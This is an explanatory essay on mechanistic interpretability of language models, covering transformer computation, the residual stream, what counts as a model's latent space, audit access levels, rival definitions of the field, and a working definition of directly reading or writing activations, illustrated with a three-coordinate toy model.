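# Mechanistic interpretability of language models: what counts as operating on a model's latent space

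## How a language model computes, and where its latent space is

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce an answer by running such a program repeatedly, adding one small piece of text each time. The program's intermediate results, between the input text and the probabilities, are long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations or hidden states. They call the space that contains these lists the model's latent space.

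Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's activations, and the operations that produce them, to explain what the model does, though researchers disagree about exactly where the field ends. The activations need explaining because nobody designs them. Engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field's bearing on AI safety. The safety applications in the survey include monitoring a model, steering its behaviour and editing what it knows. People describe such methods as working "in latent space", and the phrase has spread to some methods that handle only text. To tell these two kinds of method apart, we need to know fairly exactly what a model computes and at which point.

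### From text to the next token

Nearly all of today's chat assistants run on transformers, a neural-network design that dates from 2017. Before a transformer can do anything with a sentence, a small program cuts the sentence into tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a finite list, the vocabulary. "The sky is" might become three tokens. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, an ordered list of numbers that training has settled, and the model starts by looking these vectors up. They are the input embeddings. In the notation of Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, the vector at position i before any layer has run is

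hᵢ⁽⁰⁾ = e(xᵢ) + pᵢ

where xᵢ is the token at position i, e(xᵢ) is its embedding, and pᵢ is a vector that encodes the position. (Many newer models bring in the position during the attention step instead.)

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers in the vectors but keeps one vector per token, always of the same length. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, Gaperon's layers output 32,000 vectors, or about 131 million numbers, before the model generates the first word of its reply.

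A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which carries information from one position to another. At each position, the model multiplies the vector by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In the phrase "river bank", attention can add information about rivers to the vector at "bank". A layer has several attention heads that each do this in parallel, and it adds up their outputs.

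The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (typically four times as long), applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting every negative number to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. Researchers usually call the entries of the longer list the model's neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform that information or retrieve facts.

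Since no position can draw on later ones, only the last position has access to the whole text, and the model takes its prediction from there. It compares the final vector h at that position with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token t, its logit, is

ℓ(t) = wₜ · h + bₜ

Here wₜ is the stored vector for t, the dot means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and summing, and bₜ is a constant, often zero. A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

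p(t) = e^ℓ(t) / (sum of e^ℓ(s) over all tokens s)

The program picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. It then repeats the whole computation on the longer text.

### The residual stream

The outputs of attention and of the MLP do not replace the vector that was there before. The model adds them to it. For layer number ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step to which we will return, the computation is

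hₗ′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = hₗ′ + MLPₗ(hₗ′)

The symbol hₗ₋₁ stands for the vectors that leave the previous layer, one for each token, and h₀ stands for the input embeddings. Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) is the output of this layer's attention, which at each position may depend on the vectors at earlier positions too. hₗ′ is the halfway result, MLPₗ(hₗ′) is what the MLP computes from it, and hₗ is what the layer hands on. Substituting the first line into the second gives the form that people usually quote:

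hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(hₗ′)

For example, suppose each vector has only three numbers, and the vector at some position is (1, 0, 1) when it reaches a layer. Attention adds (2, 0, 0), so the halfway result is (3, 0, 1). The MLP then adds (0, 1, 0), so the layer's output at that position is (3, 1, 1).

Applying the equation to every layer in turn shows that the final vector is the sum of the input embedding and everything the attention and MLP steps have added to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream, now its usual name in transformers, and made it the centre of their account. They say that a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to the stream by adding to it. Both terms refer to operations within the model, not to a researcher inspecting or altering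 the stream from outside.

The additive form makes much of the later work possible, because it lets a researcher work out how much each component contributed to a given vector. The omitted step, layer normalisation, complicates this a little, because real models use it to rescale the vector before attention and before the MLP. Barez and colleagues make the standard approximation of leaving it out, arguing that, for a fixed input, most of it can be absorbed into the neighbouring matrices and the rest only changes the relative size of the contributions.

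Elhage and colleagues make two further observations that matter for interpreting these vectors. First, the individual coordinates of the stream have no special standing. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 1,207 to mean anything on its own. Second, the input embeddings and the vectors that produce the logits mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which number in the hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The remaining dimensions are free to carry information from one layer to another, so a vector may contain a good deal that has no direct effect on the next token.

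### A toy model

A model with vectors of three numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "no", is enough to show most of the distinctions that matter. The logit of "yes" is the first coordinate of the final activation, the logit of "no" is the second, and nothing uses the third. (In the notation above, the stored vector for "yes" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "no" is (0, 1, 0), and both constants are zero.) Unlike the coordinates in a real model, each of these either has its own meaning or is unused.

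Three prompts, A, B and C, lead to three final activations:

| Prompt | Final activation | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| B | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| C | (4, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |

For prompt A, the probability of "yes" is e³ / (e³ + e¹), which is 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72), or 0.88. For prompt B, it is e¹ / (e¹ + e²), which is 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 0.27. A program that always picks the more likely word answers "yes" to A and "no" to B. Prompt C has different activation vectors from A but the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no" in both prompts.

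### Where the term "latent space" comes from

Statisticians call a variable "latent" when they can't measure it directly and have to infer it from things they can measure. For example, psychologists treat extraversion as a latent variable when they estimate it from answers to a questionnaire. The idea entered modern image generation largely through Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). They assume that each data point x, such as a picture, is produced by first picking an unobserved vector z at random and then generating x in a way that depends on z. One network, the encoder, estimates which z could have produced a given x, and another, the decoder, goes from z back to x. They call z a "latent representation or *code*".

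Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues applied this on a large scale in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Training a strong image generator directly on pixels often took hundreds of days of processor time. The team first trained an encoder that shrinks a picture and a decoder that restores it almost unchanged. At a reduction factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid of codes. The generator works entirely on these grids, and the decoder turns the finished grid into a picture in one pass. Most current generators of images, sound and video follow this two-stage plan, according to *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025).

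The term "latent space" has a looser sense for language models than for image models. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), defines a language model's latent space as the family of its hidden-state spaces, the continuous spaces a text passes through between its tokens and the probabilities for the next one. Training pushes an image model's codes to preserve the picture, so a point midway between two codes usually decodes to a sensible picture. A language model is trained only to predict the next token, with no explicit constraint on the geometry, so a point midway between two activations is not guaranteed to correspond to a sensible text, or to any text. A language model also does not compress its input as an image model does, since a single vocabulary entry becomes 4,096 numbers in a model like Gaperon.

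The numbers aren't latent in the statistician's sense either, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine can print them all exactly and has to infer only what they mean.

The latent space also contains more states than text can produce. For each layer, Mabrok defines the set of hidden states that some sequence of tokens produces there, which can be called prompt-reachable states. In six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, Mabrok estimates that the number of dimensions along which the hidden states vary is only about 1 to 3 percent of the number of coordinates in each vector. These models are small by current standards (the largest has 1.5 billion weights), so the percentage may not hold for the newest ones, but the distinction between the whole space and the prompt-reachable states still applies to them.

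### Neighbours that are easy to confuse with it

The latent space begins at the input embeddings. They have the same length as the activations that follow, but the model looks them up in a table, so "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank". Only the later layers make the two vectors differ in response to the surrounding words. Researchers often call the later vectors "embeddings" too, but Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream", partly because the vector at one token may hold information about other tokens.

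"Embedding" also commonly refers to the output of a separate embedding model. Search engines and document databases use these models to turn a whole passage into one vector, so that passages on similar subjects have vectors that are close together. If a company runs a chatbot's answers through such a model and looks for suspicious clusters, it is working with the embedding model's latent space, not the chatbot's, because it took only text from the chatbot.

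Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations are computed anew for every text. In the toy model, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are weights and (3, 1, 1) is an activation. Yu and colleagues separate the two by giving tokens, hidden states and weights their own spaces and symbols. Logits come at the end of the computation. They are also numbers that the public never sees, but each one corresponds to a particular token, and they don't directly show how the earlier layers produced them.

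Written reasoning is the case that misleads most easily. Many models write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies may hide these steps from the user. Hidden or not, they consist of tokens. The model produced each one by way of logits and a choice from the vocabulary, and then took it in again as input. Yu and colleagues stress how much can be lost on the way, since a finite vocabulary cannot express every difference between two vectors. (Some experimental models skip the words and feed a hidden state back in as the next input; for them the intermediate steps really are activations.)

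### Levels of access to a model

A person's access to these quantities depends on who runs the model. Someone who uses it through a website sees only text. In the toy model, such a user can estimate the 0.88 probability of "yes" by sending prompt A many times, but cannot tell A from C by the answers. An interface that returns probabilities gives the 0.88 directly, but the figure is the same for both prompts. Raw logits distinguish them, since A has 3 and 1 while C has 4 and 2. The third coordinate, which is 1 for A and 0 for C, is visible only in the activations.

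The toy model exaggerates here, because real vocabularies usually contain many more tokens than the final vector has coordinates. A complete set of logits therefore narrows that vector down considerably. Even log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, may let an outsider work out how many coordinates a model's vectors have, which is one reason companies hesitate to release log-probabilities. Logits still don't reveal the activations at earlier layers and positions.

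A gradient measures how much an output would change if an internal number changed slightly. The gradient of the "yes" logit with respect to the toy model's final activation is (1, 0, 0), so raising the first coordinate by a small amount raises the logit by the same amount, and changing either of the other two has no effect. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can compute all the other quantities and can also change the model.

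Auditors and regulators tend to sort access to a model into coarser categories, called black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes these terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and studying outputs, grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. The paper also describes de facto white-box access, in which outsiders can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often have only black-box access, sometimes including the chain of thought.

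Papers use the label "grey-box" inconsistently. Casper and colleagues say grey-box access can include neuron activations, yet their overview of techniques lists mechanistic interpretability as possible only with de facto white-box access or more. Charnock and colleagues class observing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. They also class further training on one's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues require more access for it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, a grey-box investigator is typically a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs, the prompts and the records of which tools the model used, but no access to its internals. A team reported to have had "grey-box access" may therefore have seen activations at every layer or none at all.

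## What "mechanistic interpretability" means, and what its claims say

The term "mechanistic interpretability" is nearly as unsettled as "grey-box". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes in a footnote that the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. A company that says it monitors its model "mechanistically" may therefore have trained one small classifier or analyzed a computation step by step.

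### Four uses of the name

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most interpretability research dealt with image classifiers. Researchers were losing confidence in the dominant tool, the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the study of circuits (groups of connected components that together produce a behaviour) from work on saliency maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), the researchers around Olah turned to language models in 2021. An older community had already been studying these models' activations for years, and the name spread across both groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four current uses of the term.

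Their narrow technical definition covers research that discovers the causal mechanisms by which a model's intermediate representations turn input into output, in whole or in part. A causal mechanism here is a function that turns some of the model's variables, the causes, into others, the effects. The definition excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs, because they skip the intermediate steps. It also excludes work that describes activations, or correlates them with something, without showing what they cause. Some researchers want a still narrower definition that admits only a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the field's early work.

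The broad technical definition covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the term may inevitably have drifted towards this use, because reverse-engineering a network requires looking inside it first.

The other two uses are cultural. In the narrow one, "mechanistic" means that a paper comes from the community that formed around Olah's work and the AI safety movement, so the same experiment may or may not count depending on who ran it. In the broad one, it means any interpretability research at all. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers now often class probes, the small classifiers that predict a property from activations, as mechanistic, although probes existed long before the field did. The cultural uses help explain who reads and cites whom, but not what a method does, so the rest of this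 section leaves them aside.

### Stricter definitions

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the explanations it produces, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, up to the probabilities it gives for the next token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "language model system" for the larger setup, which includes the program that picks a token, the tools a chatbot can use and any automated prompting. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading its chain of thought is system-level, so it doesn't qualify as mechanistic interpretability.

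An explanation is "ontic" if it refers to things that really exist in the network. A non-ontic explanation uses idealisations that help people predict or understand the network but may not correspond to anything real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that one account of how circuits compete during training is non-ontic, because it relies on a hypothesised quantity called efficiency.

A causal-mechanistic explanation traces a process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with three alternatives. One can explain ice cream sales by their correlation with temperature, the heart by its purpose of pumping blood, or the structure of human languages by general laws of grammar, but none of these explanations describes how the thing comes about.

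An explanation is falsifiable, in the sense that goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The claim "this layer deals with abstract meaning" is hard to falsify until somebody says what the layer should do with a particular prompt.

Barez and colleagues define the field by its methods instead. For them, mechanistic analysis has to engage with the model's internals and establish cause and effect by intervening on them. They contrast this with behavioural interpretability, which studies only a finite set of inputs and outputs. A probe alone doesn't meet their definition, because it shows only that someone can predict a property from the activations. It can meet the definition if researchers then change the activations along the direction the probe found and observe the effect on the output. Even this survey isn't consistent, though. A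 later definition requires only that researchers examine the model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, and elsewhere the survey describes probes as one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability.

### Five test cases

How much do these differences matter in practice? Five pieces of research, all of them realistic, bring them out.

One team has a saliency map that colours the words of a prompt by how strongly each affects the output. A second team has a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse a request. A third team has a steering vector that makes the model refuse when they add it to the activations, though nobody can explain why it works.

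The fourth case is a careful prompting experiment. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes a good example by McCoy and colleagues, who tested a language model on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model could decode text in such a cipher but had trouble encoding text in the same one. It also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with others.

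The last case is a traced circuit. Given the sequence "ABABA", a model may predict "B" using induction heads, where some attention heads find an earlier "A" and others attend to the token after it.

| Case | Narrow technical definition | Broad technical definition | Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions | Barez and colleagues' two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No | No | No | No |
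| Linear probe | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unexplained steering vector | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompting experiment | No | No | No | No |
| Traced circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has no gaps | Yes, if interventions confirm it |

The saliency map fails everywhere, which may seem odd, since computing one usually means running gradients back through the entire network. But the finished map is a statement about the words in the prompt and leaves out what the model did with them. A method can need white-box access without being mechanistic. (If researchers compute the same scores for internal features instead of words, Barez and colleagues say, the method starts to overlap with mechanistic ones.)

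The prompting experiment fails instead because it doesn't identify the steps between the prompt and the answer. It is causal, because the experimenters changed one thing and watched the answers change, and it is falsifiable.

The circuit's only problem is that it is incomplete. Induction heads account for one part of the path from input to output, but they don't explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. They therefore don't meet the strictest version of the narrow definition, which requires an end-to-end explanation. They also fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ban on gaps, unless that one part is all that needs explaining.

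That leaves the probe and the steering vector in dispute, both basic tools for monitoring and controlling models. The steering vector is harder to classify. It meets both of Barez and colleagues' criteria because it intervenes on activations and changes behaviour, but it explains nothing, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit only explanations. The narrow technical definition could include or exclude it, depending on whether demonstrating an effect counts as discovering part of a mechanism. Barez and colleagues seem to recognise the difficulty, since they warn against taking successful steering as a mechanistic explanation.

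### Presence, use, mechanism and control

Four claims are easy to confuse in mechanistic interpretability: that some information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, that a given set of parts is the mechanism, and that changing something inside the model controls its behaviour. Much of the confusion goes away if one asks which of these claims a result supports, whatever the method is called.

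The toy model from the previous section shows that a model can contain information it doesn't use. A probe that reads the unused third coordinate would always distinguish prompts A and C, yet setting that coordinate to 50 would change neither logit.

Something similar happens in real models. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites work by Sudheendra and Srivastava on whether a model can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The researchers could decode validity from the hidden states almost perfectly with a probe, even where the model's answers were close to chance. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had weak and nonspecific effects compared with changing them along random directions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a similar result from a study of human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category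 from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised what they saw.

For some purposes, it is enough that the information is present. For example, a filter that flags dangerous requests needs a reliable signal, but it matters little whether the model itself relies on that signal. A failed probe also doesn't show that information is absent, since it may be in a form that this kind of probe cannot detect.

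To show that a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to intervene on them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their test from the philosopher Harding: researchers remove the information from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at the task. Harding also asks for a test of misrepresentation, in which researchers copy the information that one text has some property into the model's run on another text. The model should then become more likely to treat the second text as having that property. An activation pattern counts as a representation of a property if a probe can read the property from it and it passes both tests.

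But these tests don't establish what the parts do. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out that if removing a component reliably damages a behaviour, we know that the behaviour needs the component, but not what information the component carries or why the model needs it. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary problem. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits downstream, which made the region look more essential to singing than it was. In language models, removal can also make a component look less important than it is. When researchers switch off an attention head, later components partly compensate, so a small effect is weak evidence that the head was doing nothing.

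*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce or maintain some phenomenon. A list of the parts that matter is therefore not enough to describe a mechanism, and finding out how the parts are organised takes experiments of its own. Hu and colleagues describe one in mice, where activity in both halves of a motor area predicts the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the animal had to move. Together, these results show that either half can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone could not have shown.

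Another problem is that calling something "the" mechanism behind a behaviour implies that there is only one. Suppose a team copies the activations of a few attention heads from one run into another and the answer changes as predicted. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this shows the heads can bring about the change. Other heads might do so equally well, so the team can't yet claim to have found the only mechanism.

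Control is the claim people most often mistake for one of the others, I suspect because it is so impressive to watch. In the toy model, adding (0, 3, 0) to prompt A's final activation gives (3, 4, 1). The probability of "yes" drops from 0.88 to 0.27, the same as for prompt B. But B's activation is (1, 2, 0), and the toy model never reached "no" through (3, 4, 1) without the intervention.

Real steering vectors can also change a model's output without revealing the mechanism behind it. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives the example of a direction that tracks entropy, roughly how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Pushing activations along it may steer the output well, but the direction need not represent what the model believes about the subject. Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector a control handle. If adding one makes a model refuse more often, researchers know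 that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not whether the vector is the model's refusal mechanism or will still work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's training).

Identifying a mechanism also doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour it produces. Barez and colleagues note that even a causally validated mechanism may not let researchers control the behaviour reliably, partly because other components can take over its function.

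Joshi and colleagues checked whether papers claim more than they have shown. They compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the kind of evidence behind each: a correlation, the effect of an intervention, or a conclusion about what would have happened in a particular case. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. Much depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues blame the field's immature vocabulary, not unreliable findings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for sections that set out what must be true for the evidence to single out the claimed explanation. They found none in the 10 papers they chose or in a further audit of 30. A paper can state its assumptions elsewhere, so the missing sections are a weaker sign of overclaiming than the mismatched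 claims.

### Does the definition matter?

Stephen Casper, the lead author of the paper on black-box audits, thinks it matters very little. *EIS II*, part of his series on interpretability for engineers, opens with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google image system labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a researcher called Alice traces the neurons and weights involved and supports her hypothesis with five types of evidence. Another researcher edits the model based on her hypothesis, and it starts to classify many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few Black people. He suggests adding more and retraining, which mostly solves the problem.

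Casper concludes that interpretability tools are interchangeable with any other means of describing, evaluating or debugging a model. Test scores, facts about the training data and traced circuits should all be judged by the same standard, and engineers should use whichever helps. Treating mechanistic work as a separate category means judging it by a different standard.

The parable is limited evidence because Casper decided who would succeed. One reader replied that Google's remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the system from labelling anything a gorilla. This required neither Alice's method nor Bob's, and it removed the embarrassing output without teaching the system to tell gorillas from people. Another reader compared mechanistic methods to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in almost every respect but still deserved development. That is a fair argument for funding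 the research, but not for relying on the methods today.

Joshi and colleagues give a more substantial answer to a related view, that researchers should judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. They argue that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test and then fail elsewhere. An engineer who wants to know when a fix will stop working therefore still has to ask what the model uses and how. Casper is probably right that the label settles nothing for an engineer, but the four claims remain distinct. Alice's misfortune illustrates the difference, because she had evidence for a mechanism and her colleague treated it as a guarantee of control.

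Williams and colleagues object instead to separating behaviour from mechanism, a dichotomy they call "at best, misleading". Researchers who switch off a component or add a steering vector usually learn what it did by watching the model's behaviour. They can also use behaviour to identify what needs explaining and to narrow down the possible explanations. An algorithm may fail in characteristic ways, so testing a model on well-chosen unusual prompts can provide evidence for or against a hypothesis about its internals. In the cipher experiment, for example, the model did much better with the shifts that are common online, which suggests that it was not applying one general rule for shifting letters.

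Holtzman and Tan reach a similar position starting from prompting. They treat prompting studies and interventions on activations as causal experiments at different levels of the system, and compare the first to behavioural psychology and the second to cognitive neuroscience.

All this is a good reason to use both kinds of evidence, but they are still different kinds, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. Small networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock) can learn different algorithms for the same sums, which researchers call "the clock" and "the pizza". Williams and colleagues accept that success at a task doesn't reveal how a model carries it out, but they are persuasive about what can serve as evidence about a mechanism. A prompting experiment can support or undermine a claim about a model's activations, even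 though the experimenter never reads or changes them.

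## Direct reading and direct writing: a working definition

From here on, a method counts as operating on a model's latent space if it reads activations directly, writes to them directly, or both. Direct reading means using activations as data. Direct writing means replacing or altering activations during a run while keeping the input text and weights the same. This definition avoids the word "mechanistic", which has too many meanings to distinguish methods that work on a model's activations from those that work only on its text.

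This definition is a stipulation. It is wider than most definitions of mechanistic interpretability because it doesn't require an explanation, so it covers a plain probe and an unexplained steering vector. It is narrower in one respect, because it excludes studying the weight matrices without running the model, which may count as mechanistic interpretability but doesn't involve activations.

### Setting a variable by hand

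The idea of direct writing comes from the interventionist view of causation, on which, roughly, C causes E if changing C in the right way would change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show why the way matters. Low air pressure both lowers the reading and brings storms, so a low reading helps predict a storm, but turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes an intervention as setting a variable to a chosen value, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. The philosopher James Woodward adds further conditions, including that the intervention must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable. Giving patients a useless drug fails this condition if they recover because they expect to.

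In a language model, the variable is an activation. Earlier parts of the model normally determine it, but a researcher can overwrite it and let the later layers run as usual. Changing a word of the prompt is a much blunter operation. It can alter the activations at that position and every later one, in every layer, so if the answer changes, nobody can tell which activation was responsible. (Whether prompting should count as operating on the latent space anyway is a dispute of its own.)

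*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops this view of causation for neural networks. It describes interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs the model on one text but sets some of its activations to the values they would have had on another. For example, a researcher could run the toy model on prompt B but replace the first coordinate of its final activation with the one from prompt A. This changes the activation from (1, 2, 0) to (3, 2, 0) and raises the probability of "yes" from 0.27 to 0.73.

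Steering adds something to the value the model has computed instead of fixing the value outright. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define it by a formula that amounts to

r̃ᵢ = F(earlier activations, sᵢ; Θ) + λv

Here F computes the activation at position i from the earlier activations, the current token sᵢ and the weights Θ. The steering vector is v, and λ sets its strength. Steering is a clear case of direct writing because the researcher changes the activation without changing sᵢ or Θ. To cover such cases, Geiger and colleagues extend the definition of intervention to include any rule that turns the old way of computing a variable into a new one.

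### The substitution test

One test for direct writing is whether a method changes the activations while the input text and weights stay the same. Steering and activation patching pass. Fine-tuning fails because it changes the weights, and prompting fails because it changes the text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) separates steering from fine-tuning and prompting in much the same way, and describes steering's effects as local and reversible.

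Once steering changes a word in the reply, the model computes the next word from different text, so its activations would differ from those in the unsteered run even if the steering stopped there. One should therefore compare the two runs only up to the first changed word, or force the same reply in both.

A method reads a model's latent space directly if its verdict could change when the activations change but the whole transcript, including any hidden chain of thought, stays the same. The transcript has to stay fixed because activations affect the words, so even a filter on the words responds to activations indirectly. With the words fixed, a keyword filter must give the same verdict, and so must a second language model that grades the first one's replies, but a probe's verdict could change.

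For methods that use logits, the test should hold the logits fixed as well as the text. The latent space ends before the logits, but changing the final activation may change them even when the chosen words stay the same. A monitor that flags unconfident answers from their probabilities alone fails this test, because it uses more than the text but doesn't read activations.

### Two models with the same answers

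The toy model can show what a text-only method misses. Suppose someone builds a twin by swapping the first and third coordinates of every final activation and changing the output rule to match, so that the logit of "yes" comes from the third coordinate and the logit of "no" still comes from the second.

| Prompt | Activation in the original | Activation in the twin | Logits of "yes" and "no" in both | Probability of "yes" in both |
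|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) | 3 and 1 | 0.88 |
| B | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0.27 |
| C | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 4) | 4 and 2 | 0.88 |

Prompting, like any other text-only method, cannot distinguish the two models, because each reply has the same probability under both.

A probe that flags a prompt whenever the third coordinate is above 0.5 flags only A on the original but flags all three prompts on the twin. A new probe trained on the twin would work as well as the old one did on the original, so the twin is no harder to read, but a probe's verdict depends on activations and a text filter's does not. Writing also affects the two differently. Adding (3, 0, 0) to the original's activation for B gives (4, 2, 0), which raises the probability of "yes" from 0.27 to 0.88. The same addition in the twin gives (3, 2, 1) and leaves the probability unchanged, because the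 twin's output rule ignores the first coordinate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case without neural networks. Two systems of equations for X, Y and Z have the same solutions, so they imply the same correlations, but Y affects Z in only one of them. The two systems therefore imply different results if somebody sets Y by hand.

Geiger and colleagues point out that one can represent any model's behaviour as a causal model with just two variables, the input and the output it causes, leaving out everything in between. LIME, a popular explanation tool, fits a simple model to a complicated model's outputs on inputs close to a given input. It gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, even if their internal structures differ, and its proponents present this as an advantage. Geiger and colleagues object that such a method reveals nothing meaningful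 about the causal structure between input and output.

A real network has an enormous number of equivalents, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves every output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! possible orders for d neurons, so even a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800.

The residual stream can also be rotated, as Elhage and colleagues observed, and the algebra is short. Write h for an activation, W for a matrix that the next layer multiplies it by, and Q for a rotation, with Qᵀ as its reverse. Then

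(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

because Q and Qᵀ cancel. *ARO* (2026) adds that the embeddings, all the layers and the output step must share the same rotation. The normalisation step matters as well. The result holds exactly for a common variant that only rescales the vector, but the older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which gives one direction a special status, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

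Engineers build rotated models in practice. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models to remove extreme values from their activations, so that the models can run with four-bit numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), which studies whether two models were trained independently, proves that a rotated model gives the same outputs as the original on every input and notes that such changes can generally go undetected.

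A twin is the same model with its labels moved around, but text-only methods are equally unable to detect larger differences between models. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) studies small networks that draw a picture by turning the coordinates of each pixel into a colour. In one network that draws a skull, the internal representations also show the picture's symmetry. Conventional training usually produces two uncorrelated pathways for the two sides instead, which researchers can see when they perturb the weights.

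Barez and colleagues raise the version that matters for safety, in which two models behave the same but one may rely on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. "The same" here must mean the same on tested inputs, because the shortcut could never fail if the models agreed on every possible input.

### If the text determines the activations

The most serious objection to treating direct reading as special is that, with the weights fixed, the text determines the activations. Chance enters only when the program samples a token. It is therefore unclear what anyone could learn from the activations that isn't already in the text.

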